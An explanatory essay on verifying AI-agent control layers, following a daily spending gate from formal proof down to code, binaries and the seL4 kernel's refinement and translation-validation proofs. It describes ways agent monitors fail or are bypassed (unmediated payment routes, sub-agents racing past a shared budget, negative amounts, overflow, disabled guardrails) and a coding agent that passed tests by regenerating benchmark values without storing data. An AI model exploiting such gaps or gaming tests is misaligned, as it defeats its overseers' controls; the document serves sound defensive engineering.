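# Closing the gap between a verified safety policy and the code that enforces it

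## What must match between a proven policy and running code

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have long proved theorems about operating-system kernels and compilers, and in 2026 several groups did the same for software that supervises AI agents. In these agents, a language model chooses actions such as sending a payment, writing a file or calling a web service. The supervising software, called the control layer, allows, holds or refuses each action. A team can prove that a control layer's rules are sound and still run a program that breaks them, because the theorem is about a mathematical model and the agent interacts with running code.

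A policy is a rule that fixes which actions an agent may take in which states. The monitor is the part of the control layer that applies the policy to each action. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends a tool call, works out the state the call would lead to, and blocks the call if the policy rejects that state. The check must happen before the action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes enforcement, which controls whether an operation goes ahead, from monitoring that only observes a run. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks coding agents' system calls before the operating system carries them out, so a denied operation never takes effect.

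A model describes the monitor mathematically by specifying its possible states, its starting state, and how each request changes its state. A proof about the model can cover more cases than any test. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, comes with a theorem that seven safety conditions hold after every finite sequence of actions its benchmark policy allows.

### From the intended rule to the effect

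Six links connect what an owner wants with what happens in the world:

intended rule → formal policy → model → source code → binary → running process → effect

Suppose an owner wants an agent to spend at most $500 a day. Someone has to turn that wish into a formula, and the formula may not match it. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority from one agent to another, a "budget" is a ceiling in whole cents attached to a single token, and the verifier keeps no running total. An owner who read that field as a daily limit would be wrong even if every line of code were correct. A language model can also get the translation wrong. On one benchmark covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the meaning, though newer models may do better.

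In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people intend and the requirements they write down. Their example is a key-value store, a simple kind of database, that a coding agent made six times faster by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. It passed every correctness test because nobody had written down that it must store the data. A budget formula can also leave out part of what was intended. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) gives an example in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Two agents share a limit of 10. One spends 2 with the supervisor's signature, and the other spends 6 on its own authority. The total of 8 is within the limit, but the supervisor would not have signed that pair of amounts.

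The theorem links the policy to the model by stating that every run of the model obeys the policy. Because a computer checks each step, a faulty proof is less likely than a theorem that holds only trivially. For example, a ban on payments above the limit holds trivially in a model that has no payments. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on what an agent framework can let out, acknowledges that its automatic checks do not catch clauses that hold trivially. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which models a payment service for agents in Lean, tested for a related weakness, unused premises, by deleting eight premises one at a time. Lean rejected all eight altered proofs, so each of those premises was needed. No proof tests whether its assumptions about the system's surroundings are true. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a proof that data survives a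 crash may assume a guarantee about writing to disk that the actual device does not give.

Next, a programmer usually writes the monitor again in an ordinary programming language. Nandi and colleagues proved their theorem in Lean, but their service is in Python. They checked six recorded histories, 64 steps in total, against the model, but they have not proved that the service follows the model in all executions.

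A compiler then turns source code into a binary, and a compiler bug can change what the program does. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a Rust library that caps what agents spend on language model calls. Its ownership guarantees hold for the source code. Khan conjectures that they also hold through compilation and scheduling, but leaves this unproven and estimates that a proof would take about twelve person-months.

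The binary that runs may also not be the one that someone checked. An operator can deploy last month's build, set the limit to 500,000 instead of 50,000, or switch the monitor off to save time. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) examines this threat, in which a developer announces a public guardrail and then skips or alters it, and how users could verify that the declared guardrail ran.

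The link between the running process and its effects depends on complete mediation, which means that every effect must pass through the monitor first. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made this one of eight design principles and applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Even a perfect monitor is no help if the agent can bypass it by finding a second password for the payment account. Records cannot replace mediation either. Nandi and colleagues simulated two runs in which their payment service read identical records, although the provider collected 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other, because the extra payment had never gone through the service.

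It is easy to overestimate how close a system comes to complete mediation. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gateway for agents' tool calls inside an operating system, claimed full mediation of 123 paths. A rebuilt test harness later identified 59 reachable paths, of which 43 were mediated, and the paper withdraws the claim.

### A spending gate and its proof

The owner's $500 is 50,000 cents. The model of the gate has one state variable, *spent*, a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on, with no upper bound) that starts the day at 0. Each request has an *amount*, which is also a natural number.

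- If *spent* + *amount* ≤ 50,000, the gate allows the payment and *spent* becomes *spent* + *amount*.
- Otherwise the gate refuses and *spent* keeps its value.

The claim is that the payments the gate allows in one day never total more than 50,000 cents, however many requests arrive. The proof uses induction on the number of requests to show both that *spent* is at most 50,000 and that *spent* equals the sum of the payments allowed so far.

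Before any request, *spent* and the sum of allowed payments are both 0, so both statements hold. Now suppose they hold after *n* requests, and consider one more. If the gate refuses it, nothing changes and both still hold. If the gate allows it, the check has found that *spent* + *amount* is at most 50,000. This becomes the new value of *spent*, and the sum of allowed payments grows by the same *amount*. So both statements hold after *n* + 1 requests, and hence after any number. Without the statement about the sum, the theorem would bound only the counter and not the money.

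Nothing is wrong with this proof, and a programmer could copy its rule into code and still overspend.

If a policy is proved using natural numbers, the code's integers must behave the same way for every value they can take. Natural numbers have no maximum, but 64-bit integers do, and in some languages a sum past the maximum wraps round to a negative value that passes the check. Khan rules out overflow by explicitly assuming that every budget starts below 2⁶³ units. Natural numbers are also never negative. If the code accepts a "payment" of −10,000, the counter drops and allows another 10,000 of real spending, while *spent* stays below the limit throughout. Nandi and colleagues' spending ledger rejects negative amounts, non-integers and values outside the signed 64-bit range before it writes anything.

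Concurrency is a more serious problem, because the model checks and updates in a single step, while real code often waits between the two. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overrunning their budgets and reproduced one recurring pattern, in which several sub-agents share a budget. In the reproduction, three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each call cost 23. All three read the counter before any of them had recorded its spending, so they all went ahead and spent 69 in total. This happened in all 30 trials without safeguards, and in none with a lock around the check and a reservation made before each call.

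The model also receives the amount as a number, while the code has to parse it from a message. The code may read dollars as cents, or read one field while the payment provider charges another. Nandi and colleagues guard against this mismatch by taking the amount only from the signed checkout, so a $200 checkout with a separate note of $1 fails. The proof covers only requests that reach the gate. The model does not include payments that bypass the gate, a restart that resets the counter at noon, or a disagreement over when the day ends.

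### Trace refinement

Refinement is the relation between code and model that lets a theorem about one apply to the other. Write each run down as a trace, the finite sequence of events an outside observer could see. For the gate, let the events be the payments that go out. The model's traces are then exactly the finite sequences of amounts that add up to at most 50,000. The code refines the model if each of its traces is also a trace of the model:

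traces(code) ⊆ traces(model)

*Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (2021) uses this definition to refine system descriptions step by step, and *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) treats it as the usual meaning of a correct implementation.

A safety property rules out some bad event. Any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and no later step can repair the violation. Let *Safe* be the set of traces without the bad event. The proof about the model establishes traces(model) ⊆ *Safe*. Combined with traces(code) ⊆ traces(model), this gives traces(code) ⊆ *Safe*. If the gate's code could pay out 50,001 cents in a day, that sequence of payments would also be a trace of the model, which the induction rules out.

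Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a mechanism that only watches a program's steps and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, because it can observe past steps but not future ones. *Kairos* (2026) applies this result to agent monitors that can only release or refuse an action.

Code refines a model if the model allows every finite trace the code can produce, but such code can still break requirements that the model meets. "Every approved payment eventually goes out" is a liveness property, and a finite trace cannot show its violation, because the payment might still go out later. *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (2019) notes that code can refine a model in this sense and still deadlock where the model would continue. Secrecy is also not guaranteed, because whether an agent's messages reveal a secret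 depends on what it would have sent had the secret been different, which makes secrecy a property of the whole set of runs. In Schneider's extreme case, the set of all conceivable runs shows no correlation between two variables, but a subset of it may show a perfect one, so removing traces through refinement can create a leak.

What refinement guarantees also depends heavily on which events the traces record. If they record the gate's verdicts but not the payments, a payment that skips the gate won't appear in any trace, and refinement can hold despite that payment.

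Nobody can list all the traces, so a proof works on single steps. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) studies functions that map each state of the lower-level system to a state of the higher-level one so that steps map to steps. Forward simulation, the method used in the seL4 kernel proof, applies the same idea but uses a relation between states instead of a function. For the gate, the mapping would take a database row to the number *spent*. Nandi and colleagues list what must be proved about an implementation for it to inherit their theorem that the service's journal covers every payment. The implementation must start in a state that corresponds to the model's initial state, each of its actions must match zero or more steps of the model, every real payment and every outstanding right to make one must appear in the model's state, and the journal it exports must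 equal the model's.

### When code and model disagree

A gate that refuses every payment has only the empty trace, which adds up to 0, so the gate refines the model. More generally, Boiten (2011) points out in *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* that a system in which no operation is ever possible is an acceptable trace refinement.

Code is unsafe if it allows an action the model denies. If it denies an action the model allows, the safety theorem still holds, but the system is less useful, and the refusal occasionally does further harm if the action was a cancellation or a refund. In Khan's experiments, one version of the budget split the cap of 60 into three shares of 20 and reserved 31 for each call, so it admitted no calls. It recorded no overspending in 30 trials, the same result as the locked version, which admitted one call in three.

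Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a wrongful permission may go unnoticed in normal use, whereas users soon complain about a wrongful refusal.

A specification needs a further condition to exclude the gate that refuses everything. Boiten calls this condition enabledness, and it requires that the code can perform an operation wherever the model can. It is strict enough that a gate that refuses payments while its database is down would fail it. Event-B, a method for developing systems by successive refinements, makes enabledness optional.

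Comparing verdicts one by one can be misleading about whether the code is stricter or more permissive than the model. Suppose the requests are for 10,000 and then 45,000 cents. The model allows the first and denies the second, since the total would be 55,000. Faulty code denies the first and then allows the second. Allowing a request that the model denies looks dangerous, but the code has sent out only 45,000 cents, and the model also has a trace in which only that payment goes out. Whether a verdict is safe depends on the code's state, which differs from the model's after one wrongful refusal.

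### Four ways to connect a model to code

The strongest connection between policy and code is a proof of refinement, which covers every input and run that the mathematical model of the code can express, but nothing outside that model. *Containment Verification*, for example, proves refinement for the boundary through which its agent framework acts. Its state machine leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware, so no proof connects the deployed program to the model at those levels.

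Another way is to use the proven definition as the program, either directly or through a tool that translates it into another language, so that no programmer has to write the monitor a second time. In *Agenra* (2026), a Python program forwards each of an agent's tool calls to a core written in Lean, which checks the call against the state of the task and deducts from its quota before the tool runs. The theorems are about the same functions that run. Safety still depends on the parts around those functions, which here are the Python code that translates and carries the calls, the declared sources of data, and the behaviour of the tools.

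Translation validation checks each output of a translator instead of proving the translator correct. A separate checker compares the output, such as a binary, with its input and accepts the output only if it can establish that the two correspond. If the checker is sound, a translator bug may cause a rejected build but not a silent error. Each check covers only one output, so the next build needs a new check.

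The remaining way is differential testing, which runs two implementations, or a model and an implementation, on the same generated inputs and compares the results. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses it to connect a gate for agent frameworks to its verified model. A test program feeds both the same random sequences of operations and requires the same verdict and state after every operation. *Stop Means Stop* does not claim end-to-end refinement. An attempt to analyse the deployed gate exhaustively within bounds did not get past the standard library's data structures to the gate's own logic.

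Parity testing is differential testing of a replacement against the program it replaces, usually on a fixed set of recorded or generated cases. It suits a team that is rewriting a monitor in a new language and wants its behavior to stay the same. Because the old program is the standard of correctness, parity tests won't catch a bug that both versions share, such as letting negative payments through.

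## The seL4 proof that kernel source code follows its specification

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, and its developers have proved that this code refines a specification of its behaviour. They closed the last gap in the proof on 29 July 2009, which, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, made seL4 the first kernel with a machine-checked proof about its code. A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where a single bug can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers kept the privileged part small and moved nearly all device drivers into ordinary programs.

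Programs on seL4 get their authority from capabilities. A capability is a reference to an object, such as a region of memory or a message port, with access rights to it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so a program can't forge one. Five of the six system calls require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor.

An operator could use this to protect the spending gate. The agent, the gate and the payment client would run as three separate programs, and the agent's only outside capability would be to send messages to the gate. The agent would then have no direct route to the payment client as long as the kernel enforces capabilities correctly, so complete mediation would depend on the kernel.

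### Four descriptions of one kernel

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how the proof connects several layers, each more detailed than the one above:

- security properties, such as the rule that no program changes data without permission
- an abstract specification of what each system call does, down to the format of its arguments and the errors it reports
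- an executable specification, which fixes the algorithms and data structures, and which a tool generates from a prototype in the programming language Haskell
- the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed.

The three layers describe the scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, in increasing detail. The abstract specification lets it pick any ready thread or the idle thread. The executable specification narrows this to a search through priority queues, and the C code implements that search with arrays and pointers. Each layer removes choices that the layer above left open, as refinement permits.

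Klein and colleagues mostly used finite machine words, such as 32-bit integers, instead of natural numbers in the abstract specification. The specification therefore has to include the code's size limits. The proof about the C code revealed 34 implementation limits that the specifications had left out.

### Forward simulation

Let *s* be a state of the code and σ a state of the specification. A state relation *R* pairs them, so that *R*(σ, *s*) holds when *s* correctly represents σ. For example, a linked list in the code's memory might have to contain the same items as a tree in the specification. Forward simulation then requires three things:

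1. For every state *s* in which the code can start, the specification has a starting state σ with *R*(σ, *s*).
2. Whenever *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the code can step from *s* to *s*′, the specification can step from σ to some σ′ with *R*(σ′, *s*′).
3. Two states that *R* pairs look the same to user programs.

Any run of the code is a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, .... The starting condition gives a σ₀ that matches *s*₀. The step condition then gives a σ₁ that matches *s*₁, and so on to the end of the run. Matching states look the same from outside, so the specification can produce the same trace, which is the trace refinement of the previous section.

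The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

In this proof, one kernel step is a complete execution of the kernel, such as a system call from entry to exit. User programs run between these steps, and the original model lets them make any change to memory they can access. The proof therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Little can interfere during a step because the verified kernel runs on one processor core with interrupts mostly off, and checks for waiting interrupts only at chosen points. The race that let Khan's three sub-agents overspend can't happen inside a seL4 system call, but it can still happen in a gate that runs as a program on top of the kernel.

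The step condition usually fails if it has to hold for every conceivable state. If a list in memory is corrupted, for example, the code might do something the specification never does. The team therefore first proved invariants, properties that hold in every state the kernel can reach, and then assumed them in the simulation proof. One invariant is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply. There are more than 150 invariants, and every possible kernel step must preserve each one. In the first refinement proof, about 80 percent of the effort went into invariants and 20 percent into matching the steps.

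Klein and colleagues proved more than trace refinement requires. Their version of forward simulation also shows that the code never accesses an invalid address or breaks the rules of C as their model defines them, and they proved that every system call returns. A kernel that hung would fail these proofs, though it could still pass as a trace refinement, as Boiten describes. The proofs can also detect wrongful refusals, because the specified behaviour includes the error a caller receives.

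### Moving a capability

*Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, illustrates the proof about the C code with cteMove, a kernel function that moves a capability from one slot to another. Each slot holds a capability and two pointers that link the slot to its neighbours in a doubly linked list. The function copies the capability and the pointers to the destination and clears the source. It then makes the previous neighbour point forward to the destination and the next neighbour point back to it.

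The executable specification represents a slot as a record with named fields, while the model of C represents memory as a function from addresses to bytes. The state relation requires the bytes at each slot's address to decode to the corresponding record in the specification. The proof assumes that this relation holds when the function starts, steps through both versions of the function, and shows that the relation holds at the end. Partway through, the neighbours point to a slot that is already empty, so the invariant about the list fails for a few lines and the code must restore it.

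The two versions differ only in their null checks. The specification checks that a slot's address is not null before each pointer update. The C code makes this check for the neighbours, which may be missing at the ends of the list, but skips it for the source and the destination to save time. If either were null, the C code would write to an invalid address, while the specification would do nothing. The proof has to show that neither can be null, which requires facts like the invariant that no kernel object sits at address 0.

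The seL4 team uses a tool to translate the kernel's C code into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The tool puts a guard before every pointer access, and the proof fails unless someone shows that the pointer is aligned and not null.

### Cost and bugs

Designing, writing and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, including 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries. The first refinement proof, which showed that the design was right, took 8 person-years. The proof connecting the detailed design to the C code took only 3, largely because the executable specification had already settled most of the details. Klein and colleagues estimated that repeating the proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

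The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs. Typically, a check on user input was missing, or a side effect broke an invariant in the middle of an operation.

The proof about the C code found another 144 defects. Student projects and a port to x86 had found 16 before the proof began, but those came up in ordinary use, so we can't tell from these numbers how many defects systematic testing would have caught. Programmers had written the C code from a very precise specification that the team had already verified, and they still made about one mistake for every 60 lines. None of the mistakes were in the algorithms. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone forgot to update after a change. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt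 was active, but one piece of code checked for null instead. Many of the small errors found across the two proofs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code.

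### Carrying integrity down to C

Proving that the agent can't change the payment client's memory requires a theorem about integrity as well as functional correctness. Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation.

The security policy is a graph. Every thread and object gets a label, such as "agent", "gate" or "payments", and edges between labels carry rights such as Read, Write or Send. Klein and colleagues proved two theorems about the abstract specification. Authority confinement means no system call can give a program more authority than the graph shows. Integrity means a system call on behalf of a program changes only what the graph allows that program to change.

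Both theorems assume that the capabilities in the system initially match the graph and that the running program doesn't control anything under another label. The graph also can't let one label pass capabilities to another, so the agent may send the gate a message but not a capability. A trusted program may break these limits if someone verifies it separately.

Forward simulation extends the integrity theorem to the C code. If the C kernel takes a step from *s* to *s*′ on the agent's behalf, the specification has a matching step from σ to σ′. By the integrity theorem, the payment client's memory is the same in σ and σ′. The state relation links that memory to the client's memory in *s* and *s*′, so it is unchanged there too. Proving integrity for the C code therefore required no further reasoning about the code itself. The proofs of integrity and authority confinement together took 7.4 person-months,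 and the team estimated that a direct proof about the source code would have taken at least ten times as much effort.

### Why confidentiality needs more

Confidentiality means a program can't get information without authorisation. The proof compares two runs that differ only in the secret and shows that the program gets the same information in both.

Klein and colleagues use a one-line program to show how refinement can create the kind of leak Schneider described. The specification lets the code set a public variable v1 to either 0 or 1. The code sets v1 to 0 if a secret variable v2 is nonzero, and to 1 otherwise. The code is a correct refinement because both values are allowed, but anyone who reads v1 learns whether v2 is zero.

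The team solved it by removing from the specification every open choice whose result a user program could see, so the code can't let a secret influence them. They also kept the original specification for proofs that don't need this restriction.

The scheduler had to change too, because its decisions could let one group of programs affect when another ran. The new scheduler divides time between groups on a fixed schedule and uses priorities only within a group. The confidentiality work took 40.7 person-months in total, including 18.5 on the new specification and repairs to the earlier proofs.

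The theorem also holds only if device interrupts are off and no group destroys a resource it shares with another. With interrupts off, drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data. Until 2026, the schedule also had to stay the same while the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since built and verified a way to load different schedules at run time.

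### What a control layer on seL4 would inherit

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that the proofs take on trust. Some are pieces of the kernel itself:

- About 340 lines of Arm assembly handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct hardware access.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into its first consistent state. The starting condition of forward simulation depends on them.
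- Cache operations, and operations on the processor's store of recent address translations, must work and must not otherwise affect the kernel.

Address translation is a partial exception. The proof covers how the kernel uses it to separate programs, but the kernel's own memory accesses also go through translation. The developers listed by hand the conditions that make this safe and proved that they hold, but no machine check shows that the list is complete.

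The spending gate would inherit all of these assumptions, the assumption that the hardware works, and one about direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor. Network cards normally use DMA, and the gate needs a network to send payments. A faulty driver could direct the card to overwrite the counter *spent*, or the kernel. The Foundation says that drivers for such devices must themselves be verified. Some hardware can confine devices to certain memory, but none of the verified configurations covers it.

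The models contain no notion of time, so the proofs don't cover timing channels, through which one program may learn something about another from how long its own memory accesses take. This gap affects only the confidentiality proof, so the gate's daily limit is unaffected. But it matters for a control layer that must stop an agent from leaking a customer's card number to another agent. Sison (2026) reported in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that work on proving protection against timing channels was still under way in June 2026.

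The kernel proofs also leave the operator responsible for setting up the capabilities correctly at start-up and for making sure the gate's own code is correct. If a bug lets the gate accept negative payments, seL4 will still isolate the gate but won't prevent it from accepting them.

These assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a crash that affected all earlier versions on 32-bit Arm without hypervisor extensions, including verified configurations. The kernel faulted when a program requested a cache clean for a page that was no longer mapped. The C proof did not rule this out because it assumes that cache operations can't affect the kernel. Triggering the crash requires the authority to map and unmap memory, so an agent whose only outside capability leads to the gate could not have caused it.

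The same release fixed a bug that let one guest operating system on Arm disturb another's processor register. The bug affected 64-bit Arm even though it already had an integrity proof, because correct switching between threads is also an assumption of the proof. For the next release, 17.0.0, developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover, and the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems.

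### Which versions have which proofs

seL4 is verified only in particular configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them by processor, board and options, and two proofs that Proofcraft finished in 2026 extend the list. In the table, MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, an extension for real-time programs of differing importance.

| Configuration | C code refines specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
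|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes (August 2026) |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | yes (June 2026) | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm with MCS | in progress | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no |

Within a row, the available proofs also depend on the board and options. For example, one 32-bit Arm board has the full set of proofs, while another has only functional correctness.

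Many AI agents run on x86 servers with dozens of cores, the kind of machine the seL4 proofs cover least. The x86 proof establishes only functional correctness and excludes hardware virtualisation, and the version of seL4 that runs one kernel across several cores is unverified. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), versions 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 had a bug in the x86 virtualisation code that could crash the kernel. An operator who wants the integrity theorem has to choose Arm or RISC-V and run the kernel on a single core. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

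### When the kernel changes

A proof about code holds only for the version it describes. The seL4 team therefore rechecks its proofs automatically after each change, much as other teams rerun their tests. The check identifies which parts no longer hold, and people then have to repair them. Klein and colleagues found that a small optimisation written in a day took two or three days to verify. Verifying a fast route for common messages, only 287 lines of C, took about five person-months because the code did things in a different order from the specification.

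Verifying new features can take much longer. Proofcraft describes the MCS proof as years in the making, and the work uncovered some of the bugs that version 16.0.0 fixed. The proofs have also grown, from 480,000 lines including specifications in 2014 to more than a million by 2022 (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*). Developers try changes on a separate branch and discuss them with the verification team before adding them to the main kernel.

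AI could take over part of this work. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a language model with Isabelle's automation and proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. However, people had already found and stated those theorems, and much of the original effort went into finding the right invariants. Proofcraft's announcements of its 2026 proofs do not mention AI provers.

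## Checking the compiled seL4 kernel against its source

The seL4 proofs described so far stop at the C code. If the compiler drops a check, the running kernel lacks it even though the theorem about the source is still true. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein cite a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. They wanted to remove the compiler from seL4's trusted base, which is everything the guarantee depends on that nobody has proved correct. To do this, they checked the compiled kernel against its source instead of proving a compiler correct.

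### Origins in 1998 and 2000

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation in 1998. Their compiler turned programs in SIGNAL, a language for control software, into C. It also produced evidence that the translation was correct, which a separate validator turned into a proof. This avoided having to prove the compiler itself correct and repair that proof whenever the compiler changed.

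Necula applied the idea in 2000 to the optimisation phases of GCC, a widely used free C compiler. He aimed to make GCC more trustworthy by finding bugs, without formal proofs, and his validators usually ran faster than the compiler. According to Sewell's *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems* (2017), most later projects followed Necula in settling for best-effort validation. In 2005, Goldberg and colleagues found that C compilers had started to rearrange whole loops, which Necula's method could not handle.

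Like Pnueli's group, the seL4 team needed a proof, but theirs had to cover the output of an ordinary optimising compiler that provides no hints about how it transformed the code.

### One graph language for source and binary

Sewell and colleagues translate both the C code and the binary into a simple graph language and compare the two translations. A program in this language is a flowchart with three kinds of node, which update variables, branch on a condition or call a function. Variables hold fixed-width machine words, and another variable holds the whole memory.

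Sewell's thesis follows a small function, f, through the process. The function takes an array p and a starting index x, and for each i from x to 99 it stores g(i) in p[i], where g does simple arithmetic.

On the source side, the parser from the original seL4 proof reads the C code into Isabelle/HOL, and the tool exports the result as a graph. The graph for f sets i to x and tests whether i is below 100. If it is, the graph calls g, writes the result to address p + 4i (each integer takes four bytes), adds 1 to i and returns to the test. The graph also contains the parser's guards, such as those on pointer accesses, and a failed guard leads to a node called Err. The original proof showed that the kernel's guards never fail, so the comparison can exclude runs in which the C graph reaches Err. A proof in Isabelle/HOL connects the graph to the original C model.

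On the binary side, a decompiler works inside HOL4, another proof assistant. It looks up each instruction in a formal model of the Arm processor, which researchers at Cambridge tested extensively against real hardware. It then describes what the machine code does and proves that the description is accurate. For example, if one instruction adds registers r0 and r1 and the next shifts the sum right by one bit, the decompiler describes the pair as (r0 + r1) >>> 1. The addition is 32-bit and wraps round on overflow, so the description includes the machine behaviour that the spending gate's natural numbers left out.

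In 2013, the decompiler produced mathematical functions, and the step from those functions to graphs had no proof. By 2017, it produced graphs directly, with a proof in HOL4.

### Matching a loop that the compiler has rewritten

At optimisation level 2, GCC changes f so much that the binary looks little like the source. It copies g into f instead of calling it. It also unrolls the loop, so that each pass through the binary's loop performs two iterations of the C loop. The binary handles the first one or two values of i separately, so that i is always even when the loop tests i < 100. One test per pass is then enough, because if an even number is below 100, so is the next number.

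If x is 94, the C loop runs for 94 through 99. The binary handles 94 and 95 before its loop, 96 and 97 in the first pass, and 98 and 99 in the second.

The comparison relies on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula about data such as machine words and arrays has a solution. For code without loops, the tool writes the results of both versions as formulas over the same inputs, and the solver searches for an input on which they differ. If it shows that none exists, the two versions agree on every input. Differential testing also looks for such an input but tries only some of the possible ones.

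A loop that can run any number of times doesn't reduce to one such formula, so the tool uses induction. When x is even, it pairs the first, second and third arrivals at the start of the binary's loop with the third, fifth and seventh arrivals at the body of the C loop, and so on. The solver then checks two claims:

- Either both programs reach the first pair of arrivals, with matching memory and variables, or neither does.
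- If the programs match at one pair, then either both reach the next pair and match there too, or both leave the loop.

Each claim involves a limited number of steps, so the solver can handle it. Together they show that the loops keep matching however long they run. The tool then has to show that both versions leave the same contents in memory when they return. It does this separately for runs that never enter the binary's loop and for runs that leave it after some last matching pair. The versions would also match if both ran forever. A similar proof covers odd values of x.

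The tool has to find the pairing automatically. Its search phase guesses which registers correspond to which C variables, then uses the solver to look for a counterexample in the first few passes. A counterexample to one guess usually rules out many others. A check phase then tests the resulting proof, so a wrong guess wastes time but should not lead to a false result.

### How much of the kernel the check covered

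The 2013 kernel had about 9,500 lines of C, which GCC 4.5.1 compiled into 11,736 instructions at optimisation level 1. Sewell and colleagues proved this compilation correct for every function that the original seL4 proof covered. At level 2, the usual setting for seL4, they proved it for only part of the kernel. An operator who wanted the full result therefore had to use level 1, which slows system calls by 15 to 20 percent.

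The tool compares functions in pairs, one from the C code and one from the binary. The 2013 counts below come from Sewell and colleagues, and the 2017 counts come from Sewell. The two sets of timings come from different machines.

| Build | Pairs checked | Failures | Skipped or abandoned | Time for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, level 1 | 234 | 0 | 26 | 59 minutes |
| 2013, level 2 | 163 | 18 | 62 | 4.4 hours |
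| 2017, level 1 | 268 | 0 | 16 | 44.5 hours |
| 2017, level 2 | 258 | 3 | 16 | 106 hours |

Of the 26 pairs left out at level 1 in 2013, 21 involved functions that control the hardware, whose behaviour the seL4 proof also assumed. Three involved start-up functions with nested loops, and two belonged to the optional fast route for messages. The check also left out the kernel's hand-written assembly code. At level 2, 62 pairs were left out, 47 of them because GCC had copied hardware operations into many more functions. Most of the 18 failures occurred because GCC had restructured a loop.

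The 2017 tool could handle unrolled loops like the one in f. One of its three remaining failures was a solver timeout, and Sewell knew how to fix the other two. He expected a complete proof soon, but *Proving compilation correctness*, a project summary by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports success for only "many functions" at level 2.

Some of this coverage depended on changes to the kernel. The developers removed unused bytes between the fields of data structures, because compilers can put anything in those bytes and the tool could not handle that. They also configured GCC not to inline certain functions or make specialised copies of them. When GCC optimised for size, it made 96 such copies, and Sewell had no workaround for that build.

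### Why CompCert did not settle the matter

CompCert is a C compiler with its own correctness proof, so the team tried compiling seL4 with it, after a colleague had adjusted the source by hand. This was a problem because the seL4 and CompCert proofs use different mathematical models of C.

Let *M* be the model of the kernel's C code in the seL4 proof, and *M*′ the model of the same code in CompCert's proof. The two projects give

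traces(*M*) ⊆ traces(specification) and traces(binary) ⊆ traces(*M*′).

The two proofs combine only if traces(*M*′) ⊆ traces(*M*), which nobody had proved. Sewell, Myreen and Klein explain in *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (2018) that CompCert accepts less code as valid C than the seL4 proof does, and treats pointers and memory more abstractly. Kernel code often breaks the C standard on purpose to control the machine, and the two models are especially likely to disagree about such code. The proofs also use different proof assistants, Coq and Isabelle/HOL, whose logics are not directly compatible. Because of how the seL4 proof represents C, someone would have to prove the two models equivalent separately for each program, which would be much like validating each binary. Spinale adds in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (2025) that CompCert's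 code runs more slowly than GCC's.

Translation validation proves traces(binary) ⊆ traces(*M*) directly, with the same *M* that the seL4 proof uses, so *M* doesn't have to be a correct reading of the C standard. If the seL4 parser and GCC both deviate from a rule in the standard in the same way, the comparison still succeeds, and the binary has the properties that the team proved about *M*. If only one of them deviates and this affects the kernel's behaviour, the comparison fails and someone has to investigate.

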